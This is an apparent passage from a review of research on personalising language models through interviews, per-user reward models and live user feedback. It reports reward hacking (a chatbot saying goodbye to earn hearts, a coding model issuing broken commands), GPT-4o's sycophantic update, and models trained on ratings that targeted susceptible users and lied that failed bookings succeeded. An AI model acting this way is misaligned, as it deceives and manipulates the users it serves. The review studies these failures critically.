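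GPT-4's guesses about a person were generally better after an interview than with no information about them, although for email addresses only the invented cases gave a statistically significant improvement. The interviews' advantage over the written paragraphs was less clear. By the researchers' count, the interviews were ahead in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in all three subjects, but for the stolen bread the difference could have been chance. The gains were also smaller and less certain when the researchers scored only how well GPT-4 ranked the cases and ignored its confidence.

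Participants mostly found the interview no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and found yes-or-no questions and labelling easier. They overestimated how well their paragraphs covered their preferences. On a seven-point scale, people who had described their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3, then at 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For the stolen-bread question, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information, although this could be noise.

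### Adding reflection

People who form a preference only when asked may need more than a good question. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built an interview that is supposed to help them work out what they think. The user names a value, such as respect, and the dialogue then has two stages:

1. The system sorts examples of an agent's behaviour into clusters and shows the user a typical one from each. The user says whether the agent acted respectfully and why. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider. The user explains whether these matter, and goes back over the examples if their definition has changed.
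2. GPT-3.5 uses the conversation to judge a second set of examples. It gives each a probability of being respectful and a probability of being disrespectful, and the system asks the user about the example where these are closest.

The finished conversation serves as a personal reward model. GPT-3.5 takes it and a new example as input and predicts whether this user would call the behaviour respectful. This requires no further training, and the user can read everything the prediction is based on.

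In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched agents pick apples and collect garbage on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with an owner. They had the dialogue, limited to one round per stage, and then labelled 50 scenarios. Their ideas of respect varied a lot. Blair and colleagues found 12 features in the conversations, such as staying in one's own orchard or clearing garbage before taking apples. One participant used a single feature, others used seven, and only two participants used exactly the same features.

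The second study gave nine people dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to endanger. They agreed with one another more than the first group had, with a kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.34. In both studies the researchers compared the dialogue with a version that omitted the reflection, and with small neural networks trained on the labels of one person or of everyone:

| Accuracy on scenarios not used in training | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
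|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same system without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| One network per person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% from a list of features, 67% from images |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% from a list of features, 77% from images |

(The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful scenarios, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%.)

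Reflection added nine points in the first study and 12 in the second, though the second gain is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 27 points. Blair and colleagues describe their method as sample-efficient because it needed only four to six examples per person, but the dialogue took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. At the speed participants worked, labelling 30 scenarios took about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. For the car dilemmas, seven minutes of labelling therefore produced a better personal model than 18 minutes of conversation. A newer model than GPT-3.5, which was already old by 2025, might make better use of the conversation.

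### When a shared model does as well

Blair and colleagues conclude that individual models work best where people disagree, as they did about respect, and shared models work best where people mostly agree, as they did about the car. This is sensible, since a shared model makes mistakes about anyone who differs from the rest, and an individual model makes mistakes because it is trained on so few examples. But their two studies are weaker evidence for this conclusion than the summary suggests.

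In the car study, the shared network was clearly ahead only when the input was an image, and even then the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. When the researchers described each dilemma by 26 numbers instead, the personal networks scored 79% and the shared one 77%. The people and their disagreements were the same, but the dilemmas were easier to learn from. Thirty examples are too few for a personal network to learn both how to read an image and what a person thinks about it.

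The shared network's 48% in the first study is also too low for disagreement alone to explain. Participants agreed about respect more often than chance, so a network that had learned the majority's view should have scored above 50%. The shared network seems to have failed to learn even what people agreed on. Pooling gave it 21 opinions about each scenario but hardly any new scenarios to learn from, since everyone labelled the same 50.

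Personalisation helps when people differ and each person also supplies enough information for the difficulty of the task. Labels on dilemmas that somebody has already reduced to a few relevant features easily provide enough. Labels on open-ended chatbot replies probably don't, which is why most recent methods learn the difficult part from many people and only the remainder from each user.

### Leading questions

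An interviewer that suggests new considerations may change the views it is recording. In Blair and colleagues' first study, seven of the 21 participants went back over the examples, and five said in interviews that the system's suggestions had made them rethink what respect means. The researchers regard this as successful reflection, but it could equally mean that people adopt whatever criterion a fluent system proposes. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

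The accuracy figures are also affected by when participants labelled the scenarios. They did so after the dialogue, so their labels already reflected any change it had caused. If the system proposed a criterion and the participant adopted it, the system would predict the later labels better even if the participant had not held that criterion before. The version without reflection was scored against the same labels, so this could account for some of its nine-point deficit. Having people label some scenarios both before and after the dialogue would show how much.

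Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for such an effect. They found that similar proportions of people said yes to each test case after an interview and after writing a paragraph, which rules out a large shift of everyone in one direction. The comparison would miss shifts in opposite directions that offset each other, and with about 30 people in the paragraph group for each subject, a ten-point change on a single case would be hard to detect. Some of GPT-4's questions do sound leading. One asked about society's part in driving people to steal bread, which hints that society is to blame.

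Developers can't easily check this with simulated users either. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants, the results roughly matched the human ones on the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not on the moral question, where a leading interviewer would matter most.

### Placing a new user among earlier ones

A system can ask each person far fewer questions if it already has data on how people tend to differ. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies a simple version of this idea to the design of screens and menus. The method starts by giving every earlier user equal weight. Whenever the new user answers a question, it multiplies each earlier user's weight by the probability that the earlier user would have given the same answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

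Suppose half of the earlier users pick the joke 90% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. If a new user picks the joke once, the weight on the first half rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). If they pick it again, the weight rises to 95%. Two answers are nearly enough here because there are only two kinds of user. The system can also choose the question it expects to reveal the most about which earlier users the new user resembles.

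Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, applied this approach to reward models. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a user's comparisons and turns them into a short list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores each reply using z as well as the text:

`P(this user prefers a to b) = sigmoid( r(a, z) − r(b, z) )`

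This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a term for who is choosing. Engineers train both networks together on many people's comparisons, so that the z from some of a person's choices predicts that person's other choices. The encoder produces a range of plausible values for z, and a penalty keeps this range close to a common default unless the answers justify moving away from it. If the answers contain no information, the model should behave like a pooled one, and it did when the researchers reversed half of the answers at random.

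One of their large gains for language models came from a test in which a pooled model could not beat chance. Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one preferring the more helpful reply and one the more honest, and removed every pair of replies on which the users agreed. Any shared score therefore had to be right about one user and wrong about the other. The pooled model predicted 50% of choices correctly and the personalised model 75%. With four simulated users, who sometimes agreed, the pooled model predicted 53% and the personalised model 61%. The researchers acknowledge that they had no realistic large dataset of diverse people's choices to test on.

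### What a dozen answers gain

The strongest recent test includes real people. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, trained personalised and pooled reward models on one group of people and tested them on others who had supplied only a few comparisons:

| Source of the choices | New users | Answers from each | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots | 19 people | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |
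| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 people | 50 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 50 simulated | 10 | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| PersonalLLM | 100 simulated | 9 | 89.0% | 95.5% |

The gain for real people is three to six points, far less than the 25 points for Poddar and colleagues' two simulated users. Some of the gain on HelpSteer2 comes from comparing against a weak pooled model. An off-the-shelf reward model that the researchers had not fitted to the data scored higher, at 67.4%.

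The Chatbot Arena result is also fragile. Each of the 19 people had about 15 test comparisons, so 2.9 points amounts to roughly eight choices across the whole group, and the accuracy of both models varied by two or three points between training runs. These people were also among the site's most active users. The Reddit figures rest on more data, but *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests another method on the same data, reports about 3,750 labelled pairs for each of the 40 people, so they are better described as raters than as ordinary users.

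PerSPL needs so few answers because of how it represents a person. It learns a small number of scoring functions from all users and gives each user a personal mixture of them. On both human datasets it used only two functions. Since the two weights must add up to 1, the system learns only a single number about each new user. Twelve answers may well be enough to estimate that number, but no mixture will suit someone whose tastes neither function captures.

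Xu and colleagues also try to learn from replies that nobody has rated. They adjust the scores to make replies to different prompts comparable, use the model to label replies that it predicts with high confidence a given user would like or dislike, and train on these labels. This improved accuracy for new users by less than one point on HelpSteer2 and Reddit. Nearly all the advantage over pooling came from the shared scoring functions.

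Collecting more answers from each user soon stops improving accuracy much. Going from 10 answers to 50 raised accuracy from 65.5% to 66.0% for simulated HelpSteer2 users whose tastes differed more sharply than those in the table. *P-GenRM* (2026), which tests a language model that reasons about a user's past choices, reports 59.8% accuracy with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. These plateaus may mean that the models have learned a person's main tastes, or that they have no way to represent the rest.

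Predicting choices is only useful if it leads to replies that people like better. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons, then chose between GPT-4o's ordinary answers and versions adapted to their preferences. They picked the adapted version 67% of the time (95% interval: 57% to 77%). A preliminary study in *FSPO* (2025) found a similar rate, 68%, against an unpersonalised model. These figures are more relevant than simulated results because the people whose preferences the system had learned also judged the answers. But the first experiment did not show volunteers answers adapted to someone else. If most of the 28 liked, say, more detail, a rewrite for anyone in the group would have beaten GPT-4o's default, and a better model shared by all users would have done just as well.

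### From a profile to a better reply

Commercial chatbots with a memory feature can build a profile of a user without an interview, by keeping notes on what the user says in conversation. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested each step of such a process on logs of real conversations and found problems at every step.

The first step is to extract lasting facts about the user. A model concluded that one user was learning French from a single translation request, and that another had five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. Human annotators judged an additional 22% of the extracted facts doubtful or wrong when the conversations were real rather than machine-written. In a small trial, a second check that sent unsupported facts back for revision raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%, so this problem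 looks fixable.

The next step is to decide which facts matter for a given prompt. Annotators thought about 20% of the facts should affect the reply, while the models picked 40% to 60%. One small model picked a user's creativity as relevant to answering a simple factual question.

Finally, the researchers gave five models only the facts people had found relevant and asked for personalised replies. Annotators rated 54.6% of these equal to or worse than a generic reply. On average, personalisation slightly improved replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worsened those from the open models Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. That may be possible in principle, but these models sometimes made replies worse even with accurate and relevant information.

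The human judges in this study were three annotators who read about users they didn't know, and they agreed only modestly with one another. The users themselves might have liked the replies more, or less. Still, the result gives reason for caution about automated tests, because every AI judge rated the personalised replies more highly than the annotators did. Several of the open models gave higher ratings when a reply mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but this hardly affected the annotators' ratings.

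*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used AI judges to measure how well models follow a stated profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the profile in 79% of cases, GPT-4o in 71% and DeepSeek-V3 in 63%. A person who reviewed 200 of the verdicts agreed with 86.5% of them. The profiles are rather crude. Liang and colleagues derived them from PRISM's sliders for qualities such as factuality and safety, and counted any score of 60 or below as a low preference, although someone who set the safety slider to 60 out of 100 may well care about safety.

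### The first conversation

None of these methods can personalise for a user without some information about them. PerSPL needs a few labelled comparisons from each new user, and without them the pooled default is the sensible choice. A user's past writing can sometimes replace these comparisons. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a system that used only such writing matched Poddar and colleagues' method on three datasets. However, the study measured overlap in wording with a reference text, which has little to do with values, and a first-time user may have no past writing to offer.

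Li, Tamkin and colleagues paid participants about $12 an hour, or about a dollar for each five-minute interview, but a company would have to persuade new users to answer questions for nothing. Those who skip the questions would keep the default, and they may differ from those who answer. Choosing the questions carefully is probably the best way to reduce the burden on users. In Poddar and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, half as many questions were enough for the same performance when they were well chosen.

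### People who cannot say what they value

Interviews favour people who can explain themselves. One of Blair and colleagues' participants decided several of the harder car dilemmas by "vibes", and would presumably have had little to say to a system that asked for reasons. Comparing options, or accepting and rejecting concrete cases, suits such people better because they don't have to explain their choices. For example, the email participant who forgot about .edu recognised a valid address as soon as they saw one.

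An answer to a concrete case doesn't show which other cases it applies to. If someone says that stealing bread for a starving child is acceptable, the system still has to predict what they think about stealing medicine. The three question styles in Li, Tamkin and colleagues' experiment balance ease and breadth differently, and none was best for every subject. A practical interviewer could start with cases, propose a general rule and test it on another case, roughly as Blair and colleagues' system does, but it would again face the problem of leading questions.

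### What a value profile gives away

An interview about values can easily turn to religion, politics or family. Even harmless answers may reveal more than the user intended. Li, Tamkin and colleagues warn that small amounts of information about a person can sometimes predict a broad range of characteristics, though they did not measure this risk. Their participants could skip uncomfortable questions, but skipping a question does not prevent a system from inferring the answer.

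How much a user reveals depends on how the system stores what it learns. Blair and colleagues' reward model is the entire conversation, so the system has to keep it and send it to a language model for every judgement, but the user can read it and object to mistakes. Poddar and colleagues' list of numbers is more compact, but a user cannot tell what it reveals about them. PerSPL's single number on the human datasets contains too little information to reveal much.

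Another option is to keep no user profile. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a system that generates many candidates for one request, asks the user to compare a few pairs, and then chooses a candidate. It outperformed simpler methods both in simulations and with human users choosing food and images. A developer could delete the user's answers as soon as the system returns a result, but the user would then have to answer more questions next time.

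## Live systems that learn from user reactions

An interview takes time, and many people would skip it. But chatbot users also reveal something of what they want when they click a heart, complain about an answer or ask for it again in another form. A company can continuously collect millions of these signals at almost no cost, so they seem to solve the problems of expense, stale data and unrepresentative raters. Researchers have tried training on clicks and on follow-up messages, and the resulting systems are quite different.

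### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts and tested them on the public.

The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up clicks because hearts better predicted which new users would stay. When the share of hearts among a user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is weak evidence that hearts measure satisfaction, since people who like the chatbot for any reason will probably click hearts and come back.

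About 0.1% of replies received a heart. The training set had a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts. At that rate, those hearts came from roughly 100 million replies. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The researchers trained a small Llama model on these examples to predict the probability of a heart, which they call P[Love].

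This differs from an ordinary preference dataset because nobody compared two replies to the same prompt. To check whether that matters, Han and colleagues took the helpfulness data in Anthropic's HH, discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It ranked replies only about three percentage points less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs. But HH's raters had judged every reply. In the heart data, a 0 usually means that the user did nothing, so someone who liked the reply but never clicks on emojis counts the same as someone who disliked it.

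P[Love] scored replies with hearts above replies without them 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score also correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight P[Love] had in the reward. All three also used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both learned from annotators. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and training moved it towards the best-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drifting. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

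| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

(The safety figures come from a separate set of adversarial prompts.)

The 28% increase is convincing, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% increase is less convincing because its interval runs from less than 1% to nearly 19%. Han and colleagues also calculated that interval as if every prompt were independent, although one person may have sent many of them. An interval that accounted for this would be wider and might include zero.

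The reported loss of helpfulness is 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula converts score gaps into preference rates, which are easier to interpret. If each version's gap from the baseline were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the moderate version's replies to the baseline's about 48% of the time, and the aggressive version's about 44% of the time.

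### What people give hearts to

Replies from the retrained versions were about as long as before but more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. P[Love] was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

People often click a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version therefore began saying goodbye for no reason, and in one conversation it did so turn after turn while the user typed gibberish. This is reward hacking, since saying goodbye early earns a higher score without making the conversation better. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But goodbyes nearly tripled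 in the moderate version too, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The difference between the versions therefore seems to be one of degree.

Giving P[Love] less weight limited the problem. The researchers also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would still let the model say goodbye when the user is leaving.

The method only partly replaces raters with users, because the annotators' two rewards keep most of the weight. It also still pools users, since P[Love] does not account for who is reacting. In one respect it records less than a paid comparison does. A joke that 60% of people like and 40% find mocking would collect hearts from some of the 60% and nothing from the 40%, as if the 40% had been indifferent. The published experiment trained P[Love] once, on past hearts, so it did not test continual learning, though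 Meta could repeat the process with new hearts.

### Learning from the next message

Users can react only to replies the chatbot gives. A grieving user who wanted a religious condolence and didn't get one has no such reply to mark with a heart, but can ask for one in a follow-up message.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used people's messages to chatbots in a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). The messages came from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. GPT-4o classified 27% of the users' messages as opening requests, 40% as new requests, 27% as requests for a better answer that gave some indication of what was wrong, 5% as simple retries and about 1% as praise.

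A language model first summarises each user's past conversations as a short description, or persona, such as someone who likes answers with statistics. The researchers then create pairs of better and worse replies in one of two ways:

- *User-guided rewrites.* When a user complains or asks for a change, the model rewrites its previous reply accordingly. The rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one.
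- *User-based rewards.* The model writes 64 replies to a request. A reward model that has read the persona scores them, and the best and worst form a pair.

In both cases, direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on the pairs, with the persona as part of the input. Unlike the heart method, this links each preference to a particular person's history, but everyone shares the same trained model.

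The data are only partly natural, because Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from a small Llama model to avoid training on another company's output. A user who asked for more detail was reacting to ChatGPT's original reply, and the replacement may already have included that detail.

For the main test, the researchers set aside the last five conversations of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier conversations and compared new replies with ChatGPT's original ones. These are the win rates when the models had a persona to work with:

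| Training | Fit to the user | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Llama model) | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Replies regenerated without user feedback | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| Reward model that ignores the persona | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| User-guided rewrites | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| User-based rewards | 62.3% | 52.5% |

Training that did not use users' complaints or personas produced 17 of the 24 points of overall improvement. Learning from users added the remaining six or seven points, and about eight points on the separate measure of fit to the user. Ten human judges preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama model 73% and 74% of the time, but the judges did not compare the RLHI models with the other trained models, and they were judging replies to other people's conversations.

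The gains also depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. Without this filtering, user-guided rewrites improved the overall result by 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Jin and colleagues count "signals misaligned with common expectations" as noise in the data, but a filter that removes them may also remove the unusual preferences that critics of preference datasets want to include.

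Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. Their method shows the model the user's follow-up message and recalculates how likely each word of its previous reply would have been:

`signal for a word = log( probability with the follow-up in view / probability without it )`

Suppose a user demands a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to every word after "YES". If a word's probability falls from 50% to 5%, its signal is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, the signal is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

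Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations with clear feedback raised one model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7%. Adapting a model to an individual produced far stronger results, but the user was simulated. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model won more than 85% of comparisons with its starting version. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour. This is direct evidence that continual learning can follow a change of taste, at least when the user states it consistently and nobody else is training the same model to do the opposite.

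### When complaints make a model worse

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using follow-up messages did not reliably improve a model. They collected 20,000 WildChat conversations in which users had expressed dissatisfaction, and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new replies to the original requests, one after seeing only the request and the other after also seeing the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new replies.

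Liu and colleagues used two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions written for the purpose, while WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users:

| Training replies | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| To random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
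| To requests that drew complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| To the same requests, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones, where Vicuna did worse than before the training. With conversations from a second source, LMSYS, the complaint helped Vicuna slightly on MT-Bench and made no difference to Mistral, but it again hurt both models on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement over its starting point came from imitating a stronger model, since that improvement appeared even with random requests.

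One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. If someone asks for a plot and then complains that the y-axis has no label, training on the corrected plot teaches a model to add things people didn't ask for. Such additions are useful when a request is vague but a nuisance when it is precise.

These results fit with those of Jin and colleagues better than they first appear to. On two general tests in their experiments, learning from users' corrections was barely better than regenerating the replies (35.2% compared with 34.7% on AlpacaEval, and 51.2 compared with 50.0 on Arena-Hard), but its advantage was nearly eight points on further conversations with known users. It seems that a complaint is quite informative about the person who made it but not about what everyone else wants. This is a reason to keep follow-up messages linked to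 individuals rather than pool them.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

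According to a second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the clicks probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish a test of the update without the clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift the clicks caused.

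The account is clearer about why testing failed. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had also been used to train the update, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model was winning approval through sycophancy. Han and colleagues propose using P[Love] to screen new models before release, which would carry a similar risk if developers had also trained those models on P[Love], but they recommend combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

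OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to make sycophancy tests part of the release process, let concerns about personality block a release even when users like the model, and let some users try an early version. OpenAI's first account also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure. Han and colleagues caution that slow signals, such as whether people return, can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

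### Why agreement earns good ratings

Users' ratings are a poor check on flattery because people often like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Brief conversations with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict, but also made them trust the model more. When users sincerely give such a conversation a thumbs-up, their rating trains the model to flatter them again.

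Training a model to sound friendlier may also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to sound warm raised their error rate by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. Training Meta's chatbot to get more heart reactions made it more cheerful, so it would have been worth checking whether it also made more errors. Its lower helpfulness scores are consistent with that but could have other causes.

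User feedback is not the only source of sycophancy. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of 30 families of open models, from early in their training to release. In most families, models already gave way to users' opinions on moral questions before any training on instructions or preferences. But the later training largely determined which questions a released model would give way on. Where developers had trained a model first on example answers and then on preferences, its behaviour after the preference stage predicted these questions better than its behaviour after the first stage. A developer who ignored user ratings would therefore still have to test for sycophancy.

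### Models that singled out susceptible users

The GPT-4o update made the model agreeable to everybody. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already shown that training on ratings could produce behavior that was harder to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, on simulated conversations with users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

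In one setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist about a harmful habit or impulse. Most rated good advice highly, but a few were easily influenced and preferred encouragement. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from what they had written and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Training any model to maximise such ratings rewards this behaviour, because treating the two groups differently earns more approval than treating them alike. The effect occurred even when the model was not told outright that certain users were gullible.

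Paid raters provide some protection here because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge a reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A user's messages, however, reveal a good deal about the person who will judge the reply. Switching from raters to users therefore gives the model information it can use both to serve each person individually and to exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

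Williams and colleagues tried several remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in one setting, a booking assistant that had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

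The researchers used small models from 2024 and simulated users, and wrote that a trial with real people would be expensive and might be unethical. Later work has tested parts of the finding. The heart experiment and the GPT-4o update exposed real users to models trained partly on reactions, and Kleine Buening and colleagues studied adaptation to a simulated individual. None of this work tested whether a deployed model singles out susceptible people. For instance, Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, which would not show whether the chatbot treated two people differently in the same kind of conversation.

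### Who reacts and who stays silent

Hearts came mostly from people who were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Someone who got a correct tax calculation probably closed the window without leaving one. Training on hearts therefore gives most weight to the preferences of people who use the chatbot for company, even if they are a small share of its users. Heavy users also count for more, as they do whenever a developer pools feedback.

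Follow-up messages come from a different selection of people. WildChat conversations averaged about two and a half turns, which gave many users little chance to react, and a user who gave up after one bad answer left no complaint to learn from. Feedback was very common in the conversations that continued. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 of these by hand and found feedback in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards.

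Different signals can suggest opposite preferences. Han and colleagues found that a bubblier tone earned more hearts from Meta's users. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the tastes of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations, and it classified 84.5% as preferring a serious, formal tone and 4.9% as preferring a casual, humorous one. Meta's users may really differ from WildChat's, who often used ChatGPT for writing and coding. The model also probably treated requests for things like formal letters as signs of a liking for formality, while hearts probably mostly record friendly moments. Either way, a developer who calls one of these findings "what users want" is generalising from the users who happened to give that kind of signal.

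Some of the feedback that users do give is still missed, because a model has to detect it. In Liu and colleagues' harder test, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that the researchers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Polite or indirect complaints are probably the easiest to miss.

A developer could reduce these distortions by limiting how much any one person contributes and by giving more weight to kinds of use that attract few reactions. Neither would help with people who never react. To include them, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users directly, which brings back some of the expense that implicit feedback was supposed to avoid.

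### Safety training and false feedback

People seldom reward a refusal, even a justified one, and P[Love] sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues found that removing these cases with a simple safety classifier hardly helped, so they kept the cases and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety violations still rose from 11.4% to about 13%.

Praise is also a poor guide. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS, many came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety training and praised it when it complied. Training on that praise would undo the safety training. A system that learns from what users say therefore needs some limits that their feedback cannot remove, set by someone other than those users.

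Organised groups can exploit the same weakness. If one reply in a thousand gets a heart, a million replies yield about a thousand hearts, and a group that adds another hundred to one kind of reply supplies about 9% of the total. Williams and colleagues list deliberate steering among the risks of learning from user feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish an honest correction from a hostile one. They suggest giving the model written principles for interpreting what users say, though they did not test this. Limiting each person's influence would stop a single enthusiast but not many accounts acting together. A coordinated campaign is also hard to distinguish from a real minority whose members happen to want the same thing, so aggressive filtering could silence the people whom user feedback was meant to include.

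Fitting a separate model to each person would contain most of the harm from false feedback, because it would affect only the person who gave it. But that person could then train their own chatbot to do almost anything, which is another reason for limits that apply to everyone.

### Systems that update every few hours

By 2026, some companies were training models on users' reactions almost continuously, though for narrower purposes than general conversation. Cursor, which makes a code editor, collects billions of tokens (words and parts of words) from people using its coding model, Composer. It turns their reactions into rewards for training and can release an updated version every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the model's edits became 2.3% more likely to stay in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

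Reward hacking appeared there too. The summary describes versions of Composer that produced broken commands, apparently because failed attempts were not penalised, and others that delayed edits by asking unnecessary questions. Composer learned to ask more questions and Meta's chatbot fewer, in each case because the reward favoured it. With an update every five hours, such behaviour could reach users quickly, but engineers could also correct it quickly.

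*CARE* (2026) describes a more cautious system for a customer-service agent. It inspects live conversations around the clock but learns only from confirmed failures. A new version must pass a simulated test, then an inspection of the conversations it produced, and finally a live comparison before it replaces the current one. The simulated test uses the same cases for every candidate, and these are separate from the changing live conversations the system learns from. OpenAI had no such independent measure of sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

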